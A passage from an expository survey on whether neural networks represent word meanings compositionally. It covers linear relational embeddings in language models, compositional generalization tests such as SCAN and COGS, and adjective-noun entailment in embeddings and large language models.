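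With word2vec, by contrast, removing every sentence that contained both "Lisbon" and "Portugal" left most of the accuracy on analogies intact. Merullo and colleagues did not remove any text, so the co-occurrences themselves may not produce the linear encoding. Facts that come up often usually concern famous subjects, and a model has a great deal of other text about those subjects to learn from. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness, well below what the entity lens achieved.

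### A property of the network or of its predictions

Two networks can make identical predictions with different vectors inside. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with a vector for that word. Doubling the first number in every final hidden state and halving the first number in every word's vector leaves all the dot products unchanged. An LRE found in one network might therefore depend on that network's coordinates and be absent from another network with the same behavior.

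Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. The simplest case shows why. Write f(s) for the final hidden state after a text s, and f(s, q) for the final hidden state after s followed by a question q. Suppose an LRE connects them:

f(s, q) = A f(s) + a

Now multiply all hidden states by an invertible matrix M, and adjust the word vectors so that the predictions stay the same. The new hidden states are g(s) = M f(s), and

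g(s, q) = M A M⁻¹ g(s) + M a

The new network also has an LRE, with matrix MAM⁻¹ and constant Ma. In this case, either every network with these predictions has the LRE or none does. Cosines are less robust. Stretching one coordinate can change the angle between two vectors, so the average cosine between offsets can differ between networks that behave identically.

Networks with the same predictions can also differ in the components of their hidden states that are orthogonal to every word's vector, since these can take any values without affecting the output. Marconato and colleagues therefore require that the LRE involve only components that affect the predictions. Offsets that are parallel in one network need to be parallel in the other only within those components.

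Where the theorem applies, the predictions alone determine whether an LRE exists. LREs are therefore more than a quirk of one network, but finding one cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same predictions. The theorem also concerns final hidden states and exactly equal predictions, whereas the maps in GPT-J start from earlier layers and two separately trained models never agree exactly.

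Linearity also does not depend on meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that their definitions apply to random strings of letters as well as to words. They also consider instructions such as "Whatever follows reply with 42", which have the same answer after any text. A model that follows this instruction has a perfect LRE for it, made up of a matrix of zeros and a constant.

### Subjects as sums of their facts

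In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why subject states should encode answers linearly. Suppose a person's vector has one block of numbers for birthplace, one for occupation and so on, each containing a code for the answer. To answer a question about occupation, the model then only has to zero out the other blocks. Simple units that turn negative numbers into zero can do this if the question pushes those blocks below zero.

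Such vectors can be short, because twelve binary digits can pick out one of 4,096 answers, and doubling the number of answers requires only one more digit. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer network can store the facts about N subjects and R relations in this way, with vectors whose length is proportional to R log N. A network that instead stores the facts in its weights, as a lookup table from subject and relation to answer, needs a number of weights that grows with N × R.

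Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small networks on random facts about 4,096 made-up subjects. Given long enough vectors, the networks learned every fact, and a linear map for each relation recovered the answers from the subjects' vectors almost perfectly. When they edited a subject's vector to change one answer, the network gave the new answer and mostly kept its answers for the other relations. The causality score for GPT-J does not check for such side effects.

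In another experiment, they froze everything except the subjects' vectors, invented a new set of random facts and computed new vectors to encode them. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. It had evidently learned a general way of picking out the answer for a relation. When networks had vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78 to 84% of their errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject.

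The networks could also learn the facts without linear encoding. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, the networks could still learn all the facts if the vectors were long enough. The answers were not readable from these vectors, so the networks must have stored the facts in their weights. GPT-J might recall CEOs this way, but nobody has shown that it does.

For pretrained language models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an answer's output vector from the subject's hidden state, and tested them on subjects left out of training. On facts from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right answer first 53 to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers.

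Some of this success may come from the names themselves. On the researchers' own set of facts about people, the probes' average score was 0.69 at the best layer (with one point for ranking the right answer first, half a point for second and so on). But it was already 0.44 for the input embedding of the name's last token, before the model had processed anything else about the person. A surname can suggest a birthplace or a native language, and a probe can use that even if the model has stored no facts about the person.

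### A concept of the relation or an answer in the subject

An LRE has two parts: a matrix that turns the subject state into a contribution to the answer, and a constant that is the same for every subject. If the matrix for "capital of" represented the relation, replacing it with the matrix for another relation should make the answers wrong.

Rohweder and colleagues tried this with 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. They combined the constant from the LRE for capitals with the matrix from the LRE for largest cities, and then did the reverse. They did the same for 24 athletes, using each athlete's sport and position as the two relations. They also tried replacing the matrix with a version of the entity lens that does not subtract the reference subjects. The table shows how many answers were correct.

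| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Entity lens | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the wrong matrix, the LRE for capitals still produced 12 capitals, as many as with its own. The matrix apparently passes on information about the country that includes both its capital and its largest city, and the constant determines which one ranks first. The constant is not enough alone, since it produced no capitals without a subject. The results for the lens are less clear. It could replace the matrix for sports, but it lost about half of the answers for capitals and largest cities, so the matrices contain something beyond what a neutral prompt brings out.

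*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applies each relation's map to the subjects of other relations. Maps for relations that share a general property, such as gender or country, often worked on each other's subjects. The maps for the inside and outside colors of fruit were about equally faithful when swapped. The paper likewise concludes that the maps mostly extract a general property, such as a color or a country, and capture little of the specific relation between subject and answer.

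These results suggest that an LRE is mainly evidence about the subject's representation. The state for "France" encodes "Paris" in a form that a linear map can extract, and the edits in GPT-J show that changing such information changes the model's output. This supports the idea that a subject's representation has usable parts, though it doesn't establish that the parts have word-like meanings.

The argument that a language model has a concept of a relation depends on the map's constant term, which distinguishes capitals from largest cities and works for countries that weren't used to compute it. But researchers compute this term from prompts that state the relation in words and give examples of it. The term therefore shows that the model responds differently to "capital" and "largest city", which its correct answers to both questions had already shown. The small networks studied by Ravfogel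 and colleagues come closer to having a reusable representation of a relation, since they could apply it to new facts, but those relations were arbitrary pairings with no meaning.

The evidence from swapping matrices is also weak. It covers two pairs of relations in one model, and Rohweder and colleagues chose β after looking at many of the same subjects. Position and sport have different kinds of answers, so a constant that merely favored names of sports would explain much of the result. Fathers and mothers would otherwise make a better test, because the two relations share 748 subjects in the data set and both have people's names as answers. But their LREs almost never produce the right name, so we would learn nothing from swapping their parts.

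## Testing networks on new combinations of known words

Offsets and linear maps are patterns in a network's vectors, but researchers can also look for reusable word meanings in its behavior. They train the network on some combinations of words and test it on new combinations of those words. They call success on the new combinations compositional generalization, which is the behavioral side of systematicity.

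To build a test, researchers write a grammar that generates sentences and pairs each one with its meaning, written as a string of symbols. They train the network on sentences that leave out certain combinations of words, then check whether it produces the right strings for sentences that contain those combinations.

SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, pairs instructions with actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, and the network must then translate instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni gave this version to an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It got 99% of the test instructions wrong. A network of the same type made no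 mistakes when the test instructions were similar in kind to the training instructions.

### A hedgehog in a new role

SCAN covers only a small part of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, had networks translate a much wider range of English sentences into logical forms, formulas of the kind that linguists use to write down meanings. "A hedgehog ate the cake" has the logical form

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

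Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the corresponding word, counting from zero. Here x₁ is a hedgehog, x₄ is the cake (the asterisk marks "the"), and x₂ is an act of eating. The agent of x₂ is x₁, and its theme, the thing the action affects, is x₄. Like the verb in "Anna sleeps", the noun "hedgehog" contributes a function. This function is true of hedgehogs and false of everything else, and the structure of the sentence determines which x it applies to.

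The training set includes "hedgehog" in a single sentence, as the subject. In the test it is an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog":

\*baby(x₁); \*hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄)

Many other nouns appear as objects in training, so the training data contains the information the network needs to interpret a noun that never appeared as one. Kim and Linzen cite evidence that children make this generalization with nouns at 20 months.

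COGS has 21 kinds of held-out combination, with 1,000 test sentences for each. In 18 of them, a known word appears in a structure that occurred in training with other words. This is called lexical generalization. The other three require structural generalization, because the sentence structure itself is new.

| Seen in training | Test sentence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog | Lexical |
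| The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed | Lexical |
| The cobra helped a dog | The cobra froze | Lexical |
| Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned | Structural |
| Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced | Structural |

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two versions of an older recurrent design, the LSTM, on about 24,000 examples. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly. The networks scored 96 to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the held-out combinations, the transformer averaged 35% and the two LSTMs averaged 32% and 16%. Nearly all the correct answers were on the lexical combinations, and scores on the structural ones were close to zero.

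These scores are now outdated, as they came from networks with about ten million parameters that were trained only on COGS. The scores are still worth studying because later work showed how much they depended on things other than meaning.

### Training details and notation

Kim and Linzen followed the standard practice of stopping training once performance on familiar sentences was no longer improving. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, reran the original code without this rule, and the transformer's score on new combinations rose to 65%. A few more technical changes, such as a different scaling of the vectors, raised it to 81%. With the original rule, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 had cut the score to 2.5%. Practically every version of the network got all the familiar sentences right, so performance on those sentences didn't reveal these differences.

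None of these changes gave the network any new information about hedgehogs. Longer training may well have led it to a more general solution, in which case the 35% came from a network that was still learning. The 81% is also imperfect evidence, because COGS has no separate set of held-out combinations for choosing settings, so Csordás and colleagues had to use the test scores to find out which settings worked.

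The notation of the logical forms also affects scores. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) changed the notation without changing the meaning. COGS writes the variable x₁ as three symbols, "x", "_" and "1", and the first two are the same for every variable. Deleting those two raised a transformer's score from 74% to 92% on names that had moved from subject to object. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original notation heavily biased the network toward writing "x" after a comma, even where a name belonged. In the training answers, "x" follows a comma about 45,000 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so about 4,300 times.

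Deeply nested sentences posed a similar problem. The training sentences nest clauses at most two levels deep and the test sentences at least three, so the right answers are often longer than any in training. These answers also contain position numbers that never occurred in training. Kim and Linzen had noticed that the network ended its answer too early in 90% of its errors on these sentences. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, which added length but no deeper nesting. Their networks then did far better on nested sentences than any published system.

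The hardest sentences were those whose subject has a modifier, such as "The cake on the table burned". In training, only objects have such modifiers, and objects come late in the sentence, so the modifiers appear only at high position numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some modified objects to the front of the sentence and scattered the filler word "um" through other sentences. This raised the transformer's score from zero to about 20%. They got much larger gains, up to 83%, by adding subjects with another kind of modifier, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". Those gains are weaker evidence about notation, because training on modified subjects of any kind is close to training on the sentences left out for the test.

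Wu and colleagues also doubt that this part of COGS is fair. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner who has only seen modified objects could reasonably conclude that subjects do not take modifiers.

Notation can also make a test too easy. A simplified version of COGS drops the variables and writes "A zebra needs to walk" as

need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra))

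As Wu and colleagues point out, this means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, and the two might be different animals. Networks do better in this format. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reports earlier results of over 95% on lexical and 10% on structural sentences, compared with nearly 90% and nearly 0% in the original format. Networks improve partly because they no longer have to keep track of which zebra is which.

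The revised test, ReCOGS, numbers the variables at random and accepts any consistent renumbering. Modified subjects remained difficult: an LSTM scored 13% and a transformer 5%. Cutting the link between numbers and word positions generally lowered scores, so the original numbering had helped the networks in some places and hurt them in others.

### Words that the network has met before

COGS controls how often "hedgehog" appears in a network's training data only if the network is trained on nothing else. Pretrained language models have already been trained on a large part of the web, which surely includes sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. T5, a Google model from this period, scored 83% after further training on COGS, but it may have learned how "hedgehog" behaves as an object during pretraining.

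In 2022, researchers replaced the controlled words with made-up strings such as "bahufowu" in both the sentences and the answers. T5's score fell to between 64% and 69%. When they instead gave each word a new vector, T5 scored at most 32%, even though it had perfectly learned the training sentences containing those words. A smaller version of T5 did much better on the new vectors without pretraining (75%) than with it (28%). A general rule for nouns would work with any noun's vector, so T5 seems to have relied on something about the vectors it had learned in pretraining.

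*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms that replacing the words lowers the scores of pretrained models but not those of models trained from scratch. The study also compared six kinds of model on 18 versions of compositional tests, and the tests ranked the models differently. Two tests were more likely to rank the models similarly if their data came from the same source than if they were based on the same interpretation of compositionality. Treating a score on any one test as a measure of a general ability is therefore risky.

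*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, did significantly better than models trained from scratch on SCAN and COGS, which are both in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse. Some of the benefit must therefore come from structure that languages and code share, rather than from knowledge of particular English words.

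The same doubt applies to newer tests with pictures. Models of the CLIP family match images to captions, and researchers test whether they can tell which object in a picture has which property. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues sorted test items by whether the combination had appeared in training. On artificial data where they could control this exactly, accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the combinations were familiar. Rising scores on such benchmarks may therefore partly reflect memory of combinations seen in training.

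### Practice in learning new words

Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper instead trained a network specifically to pick up new words and combine them, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Training consisted of 100,000 short episodes, each with its own miniature language. In each episode, the network saw up to 14 instructions with their answers and then had to answer new instructions in the same language. A word like "dax" could stand for a color in one episode and an operation in the next, so the network could not store a permanent meaning for it and had to work out the meaning from the examples every time.

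Lake and Baroni gave one of these languages to 25 people as well. In it, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Three other words are operations:

- "fep" repeats the color before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" alternates the colors on either side, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

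To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one works out "wif blicket dax" (green red green) and then puts "lug" (blue) before it, which gives blue green red green. People gave the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4% of the time when Lake and Baroni sampled from its predictions. When the network always gave its most likely answer, its best run made no errors.

The network's mistakes also resembled people's. Both sometimes translated each word into exactly one color, as if "fep" were a color too. This mistake accounted for 24% of people's errors and 56% of the network's. The resemblance is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni put such mistakes into the training data at roughly the human rate.

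Lake and Baroni then adapted the method to the older tests. On the version of SCAN with "jump", the error rate dropped from 99% to 0.2%, and on lexical generalization in COGS it dropped from 6% to 0.9%. But the network got every item wrong on the structural parts of COGS and on SCAN instructions that required longer answers than those in training. They acknowledge that the method does not by itself prepare a network for kinds of generalization it was not trained on.

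Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that even the successes fall short of human-like systematicity. They examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. In 179 of them, the combination of operations also occurs in the training episodes, if one ignores which word has which meaning. The network could have memorized these combinations and only worked out which word went with which operation. This objection is weaker for the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni made sure that the language in that test did not match any training language, even after relabeling its words and colors.

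Woydt and colleagues also had the network answer every question in the 200 episodes ten times. In the three worst episodes, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In one of them, it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times". The word for "twice" appeared in only one example, which also contained the word for "three times", but several clear examples showed what the word for "three times" meant, so a careful reasoner could have told the two apart. In another episode, the network interpreted instructions with the same structure differently depending on the colors in them.

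Three episodes out of 200 are weak evidence of how the network usually performs. Lake and Baroni's participants also answered each question only once, so we don't know how consistent they would have been over ten attempts. Woydt and colleagues have a better argument based on the kind of error they found. A person who misunderstands a rule usually applies the misunderstanding consistently, but the network made the error with some colors and not others, which suggests that it has no single rule for the word.

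*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which Lake wrote with four other researchers, compares neural networks with people more favorably. It points out that large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example in a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They also produce new structures, which the small networks trained on COGS failed to handle. Even in text generated by GPT-2, a much earlier language model, about 67% of sentences had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Some of the remaining failures resemble human ones, since people and language models both judge the logic of an argument less accurately when their knowledge of the world interferes.

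The paper still reports a gap. Changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can make a language model give an unsafe answer that it otherwise would not, behavior the paper calls "more piecemeal than systematic". Its evidence for a narrower gap is a broad range of abilities rather than SCAN or COGS scores. This avoids the problems with those tests but loses their control over what the models have seen before.

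### From passing to word meanings

A network can pass the lexical part of COGS with very little in the way of word meanings. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes that this part "amounts to learning how to fill fixed templates". For sentences of the form "The A V-ed the B", the template is

\*A(x₁); \*B(x₄); V.agent(x₂, x₁) AND V.theme(x₂, x₄)

A program can translate "The baby liked the hedgehog" into the correct logical form by copying the words into slots, without any information about hedgehogs. It does equally well with "The baby liked the bahufowu". The symbols it copies are stable and reusable, but like the letter "t", they are not about anything. Kim and Linzen note that their logical forms have no built-in connection to the world, although one could link them to a database or a visual scene.

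Researchers use made-up words to rule out earlier exposure, but this better control makes the problem worse. If a network can pass with made-up words, then passing does not require information about what the words stand for. The test can show that the network handles a noun separately from its position in the sentence, which is evidence of compositional structure, but it does not show whether the network represents what the noun means.

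Handling verbs correctly requires a little more knowledge of meaning. "The hippo giggled" and "The cobra froze" have the same form, but the hippo is the agent of the giggling while the cobra is the theme of the freezing. To get both right, a network must track whether each verb's subject does something or has something happen to it, which is a small part of what the verb means. Lake and Baroni's task tests more of the meaning of its operation words. "Fep" means only that the color before it is tripled, so a network that always does this has captured the word's whole meaning, at least for that episode. Handling "hedgehog" correctly doesn't show the same, because the word's meaning involves animals that the test only names.

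### What a failure can show

A low score does not show that a network lacks reusable meanings. The transformer that scored 35% on COGS could reach 65% with more training, and a network can fail on a long sentence because it ends its output too early, regardless of how it interpreted the words. People got almost a fifth of the answers wrong in Lake and Baroni's task, but nobody concludes from this that they lack stable word meanings.

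The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. Someone who treats "fep" as a color in every instruction has the wrong meaning for the word but gives it the same meaning each time, which is all that compositionality requires. Errors that appear when one noun replaces another are harder to explain if the network builds sentences from reusable parts. T5 made errors of this kind. It could translate most sentences about hedgehogs but failed on most of the same sentences when the noun had a new vector. This is evidence against a rule that covers all nouns, though T5 may still have had stable representations of the nouns it already knew.

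## What adjective-noun phrases should entail

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A program can translate "The baby liked the hedgehog" into a logical form by copying the noun, but it can't work out what a phrase entails by copying. "Red car" and "alleged thief" have the same form, yet every red car is a car, while an alleged thief may not be a thief. An adjective and a noun form about the smallest possible phrase, so its entailments are a fairly direct test of what a system has learned about the two words.

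### Classes of adjective

Linguists sort adjectives by what such phrases entail. A red car is a car and is red, so it is also a red vehicle. A small elephant is an elephant but not a small animal. An alleged thief may or may not be a thief, and counterfeit money, on the usual view, is never money. Potts, in *Adjectives and semantic composition*, defines the classes with sets. Write ‖N‖ for the set of things that a noun N applies to:

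- Intersective (red): ‖ADJ N‖ = ‖ADJ‖ ∩ ‖N‖, the things that belong to both sets
- Subsective (skillful): ‖ADJ N‖ ⊆ ‖N‖, so every skillful surgeon is a surgeon
- Privative (counterfeit): ‖ADJ N‖ ∩ ‖N‖ = ∅, so nothing belongs to both sets

None of these rules holds for "alleged". Every intersective adjective is also subsective, but some subsective adjectives, such as "skillful", are not intersective. If Francis is a skillful surgeon and also a violinist, it does not follow that Francis is a skillful violinist. But if Francis is a French surgeon and also a violinist, it does follow that Francis is a French violinist.

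"Small" and "tall" seem to fail the same test, but the linguist Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, suggests that "tall" may be intersective but context-dependent. A really tall snowman built by a two-year-old is presumably shorter than a really tall one built by linguistics students. The noun is the same, so something else in the context must set the standard of height. If "small" works this way, it makes the same contribution to "small elephant" and "small mouse", and only the standard of size changes. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for similar variation with "good".

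Formal semantics covers all the classes of adjective by treating an adjective as a function, as it does "sleeps". "Skillful" takes the meaning of a noun and returns the meaning of the phrase. The noun's meaning has to be a property, not just the set of individuals the noun applies to. Even if the surgeons and the violinists happened to be the same people, the skillful surgeons might not be the skillful violinists.

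Partee doubts that any adjective is privative. "Is that gun real or fake?" makes sense only if "gun" can cover fake guns as well as real ones. She also notes that Polish speakers can move the words for "counterfeit" and "imaginary" away from their nouns, as they can the words for "large" and "skillful", but not the word for "alleged". She concludes that "fake" is subsective and broadens the meaning of the noun it modifies. If she is right, the noun's meaning in the phrase depends partly on the adjective.

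### Why adding vectors is not enough

Suppose that the vector for a phrase is the sum of the vectors for its two words. Then

red elephant − red animal = elephant − animal
small elephant − small animal = elephant − animal

Any entailment test that uses only the difference between two vectors must give the same result for these pairs, even though a red elephant is a red animal and a small elephant is not a small animal.

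Addition also has trouble with "fake". *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) points out that people typically count a fake watch as a watch but do not count a fake dollar bill as a dollar bill. Yet subtracting the noun's vector from the phrase's vector leaves the vector for "fake" in both cases. A more complicated test could get all these cases right, for instance by identifying the two words that were added and looking up the answer, but most of the meaning of "small" would then be in the test and not in the vector.

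*Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) raises the problem for "good". A good pencil writes well and a good sandwich tastes good, but when the two words' vectors are added, "good" contributes the same vector to both phrases. Multiplying the vectors number by number lets the noun affect what the adjective contributes, but it only scales each of the noun's numbers separately. The number that records what a pencil is for therefore can't change the number that records how well it writes.

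### Adjectives as matrices

*Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices* (Baroni and Zamparelli, 2010) treats adjectives as functions, an idea from formal semantics, and represents each function as a matrix B. The phrase vector is p = Bv, where v is the noun's vector. This is the matrix part of an LRE, with one matrix for each adjective instead of one for each relation.

Suppose that the first number in a vector describes how a thing looks and the second what it can do:

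gun = (1, 3), fake gun = (1, 0)
flower = (3, 1), fake flower = (3, 0)

Addition would need (0, −3) to make the gun fake and (0, −1) to make the flower fake, so no single vector works for both. A matrix with rows (w, x) and (y, z) has to satisfy

w + 3x = 1 and 3w + x = 3
y + 3z = 0 and 3y + z = 0

The solution is w = 1 and x = y = z = 0. This matrix keeps a thing's looks and removes its function. It also maps a new noun, watch = (2, 2), to fake watch = (2, 0). Matrices also avoid the problem with elephants, because the difference between "small elephant" and "small animal" is now B(elephant − animal), which changes with the adjective.

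Real data never fit a matrix exactly, so Baroni and Zamparelli looked for the best approximation:

1. In 2.8 billion words of text, they counted which words occurred in the same sentence as each noun. They did the same for whole phrases such as "red cover", as if each phrase were a single word.
2. They compressed the counts into vectors of 300 numbers.
3. For each adjective, they used regression to find the 300 × 300 matrix that best took the vectors of nouns to the vectors of phrases. The number of example phrases ranged from about 200 to more than 1,000, so they used a form of regression that is less prone to overfitting.
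4. To test a phrase, they left it out of the fitting, multiplied its noun by the matrix and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their similarity to the result.

They tested 26,440 phrases with 36 adjectives. The phrase's actual vector had a median rank of 170 with the matrices, 257 with addition, 448 with the noun's vector alone, and 1,000 or worse with multiplication. The matrices also carried some information about the adjectives themselves. Clustering 19 adjectives by their matrices grouped them into colors, sizes and so on at least as well as clustering them by their own vectors.

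In 2010 this was good evidence that treating adjectives as functions could work on real text, but for 27% of the phrases, the observed vector was not among the 1,000 nearest to the predicted one. Baroni and Zamparelli attribute some of these misses to flaws in the observed vectors. For example, the observed vector for "young photo" was nearest to "important song", while the predicted vector was nearest to "young image".

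The experiment did not test entailment. It counted a prediction as good if it resembled the way people use the phrase, whether or not it preserved the fact that a young engineer is an engineer. The 36 adjectives did not include "fake", "former" or "alleged", but they included "possible", which Partee puts in the same class as "alleged".

### Addition in newer embeddings

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, measured how well addition describes both old and new embeddings. They describe each item with a list of yes-or-no attributes and first check that the attributes correlate with the embeddings at all. They then look for a vector for each attribute, so that an item's embedding is roughly the sum of the vectors for its attributes:

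U ≈ AX

Here each row of U is an item's embedding, each row of A lists an item's attributes as ones and zeros, and each row of X is an attribute's vector. They compute X with one item left out, use it to predict that item's embedding, and compare the prediction with the actual embedding. As a control, they repeat the procedure after shuffling which attributes go with which item.

For sentences, the attributes were 47 concepts such as location and film genre. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of sentences with the same set of concepts, which left 90 combinations to predict. The table shows the results for SBERT (a small model that turns sentences into vectors), an OpenAI embedding model and Llama 2.

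| Model | Cosine with true embedding | Cosine, shuffled | True embedding in top five | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Adding vectors clearly predicts something about new combinations. It worked less well when Guo and colleagues built word2vec vectors from roots and endings, as in "weight" + "y" + "ly" for "weightily". The average cosine was 0.44, higher than for every shuffled version, but much of each vector remained unexplained. The two tests differ too much to show that newer embeddings are more compositional than older ones.

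Some of the success with sentences probably comes from the words the network receives as input. An SBERT sentence vector is an average over the sentence's tokens, so it is already close to a sum of word vectors before the first layer. At that point, the right embedding was in the top five 59% of the time, the same as after the last layer. For BERT, an older Google language model, the figure was 44% before any training and 48% after two million training steps.

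The shuffled controls suggest that additive composition in BERT rises and then falls during training, although Guo and colleagues conclude that it grows. The true attributes beat the shuffled ones by almost nothing in the untrained model, by 0.11 in cosine similarity after 20,000 steps and by 0.04 after two million.

In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) studied two-word combinations in embeddings from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. For nearly 9,000 compounds such as "bookstore", the sum of the two words' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the compound's own vector. A fitted linear map reached 0.87. Addition also worked well for phrases such as "red ball". In Google's and Mistral's embeddings, "red" plus "ball" was almost as similar to "red ball" as "red-colored ball" was.

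This does not show that addition accounts for entailment. The experiment used only adjectives for colors, materials, sizes and shapes, so it didn't test "fake" or "alleged". The cosines may also reflect shared words more than shared meaning. In Mistral's embeddings, addition predicted invented compounds such as "zoodough" as well as it predicted real ones, which include "dumbbell" and "hotdog", whose meanings don't come from their parts. Even a very high cosine between "alleged" plus "thief" and "alleged thief" would not show whether the model represents an alleged thief as a thief.

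### Asking language models what follows

Asking a language model directly is easier. Ross and colleagues asked several models questions such as "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?" and compared their answers with people's. A fake crowd of paid actors might count as a crowd, while one of painted dummies probably doesn't. When a short description of the situation made the answer clear, the best models, with about 70 billion parameters, did about as well as people. Most models did no worse on phrases that never occur in a large collection of web text.

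A model could answer such questions by analogy, without combining the meanings of the words. If a counterfeit watch is a watch and a scarf is an accessory like a watch, then a counterfeit scarf is probably a scarf. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, wrote a program that draws such analogies from people's judgments about common phrases. They compared the spread of its answers and Llama 3 70B's with the spread of human answers, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. On phrases absent from the web text, the program scored 0.25 at best and Llama scored 0.17. The program had only 279 phrases to work from, so a model with more examples might get further by analogy. However, the program's successes and failures had little in common with Llama's.

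Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models answer with what their hidden states contain. They used three tasks:

- AddOne, which comes from Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, adds an adjective to a sentence. "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't entail "The thief was arrested".
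- PLANE, by Bertolini, Weeds and Weir, in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, asks whether a red car is a car, a vehicle and a red vehicle.
- CompComb, which is new, has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to say which of the last two is closer in meaning to "coat".

Dhar and colleagues tested three models from each of four families: a base model, a version tuned to follow instructions and a larger model. The table gives their scores in that order, as percentages. CompComb uses accuracy, and the other two tasks use a weighted F1 score, which combines how often a model's "yes" and "no" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

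| Family | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78 / 18 / 78 | 37 / 34 / 35 | 67 / 73 / 46 |
| CodeLlama | 78 / 75 / 55 | 33 / 43 / 33 | 96 / 71 / 93 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 78 / 21 / 13 | 33 / 35 / 38 | 77 / 73 / 71 |
| Gemma 2 | 78 / 30 / 60 | 33 / 33 / 37 | 77 / 73 / 45 |

In all four families, instruction tuning lowered the score on AddOne and greater size lowered the score on CompComb. Dhar and colleagues also tested the models' hidden states. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the hidden states at every fifth layer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". These results were much steadier, consistently above a random baseline and similar for base, tuned and larger models. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information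 but often fail to use it in their answers.

The prompted scores may be weaker evidence about adjectives than this suggests. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. If half the right answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of two-thirds for "yes" and zero for "no", which averages 33.33. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne. Always answering "yes" would produce that score if about 85% of the right answers were "yes", and always answering "no" would then score about 4. Llama 2's drop from 78 to 18 could therefore be a switch from mostly "yes" to mostly "no", with no change in what the model has learned about adjectives.

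A trained classifier doesn't have this problem, because it learns from labeled examples where to draw the line between "yes" and "no". AddOne supplies 4,481 labeled examples and PLANE 60,012. Some of the gap between hidden states and answers may therefore come from comparing a classifier trained for the task with a model that wasn't.

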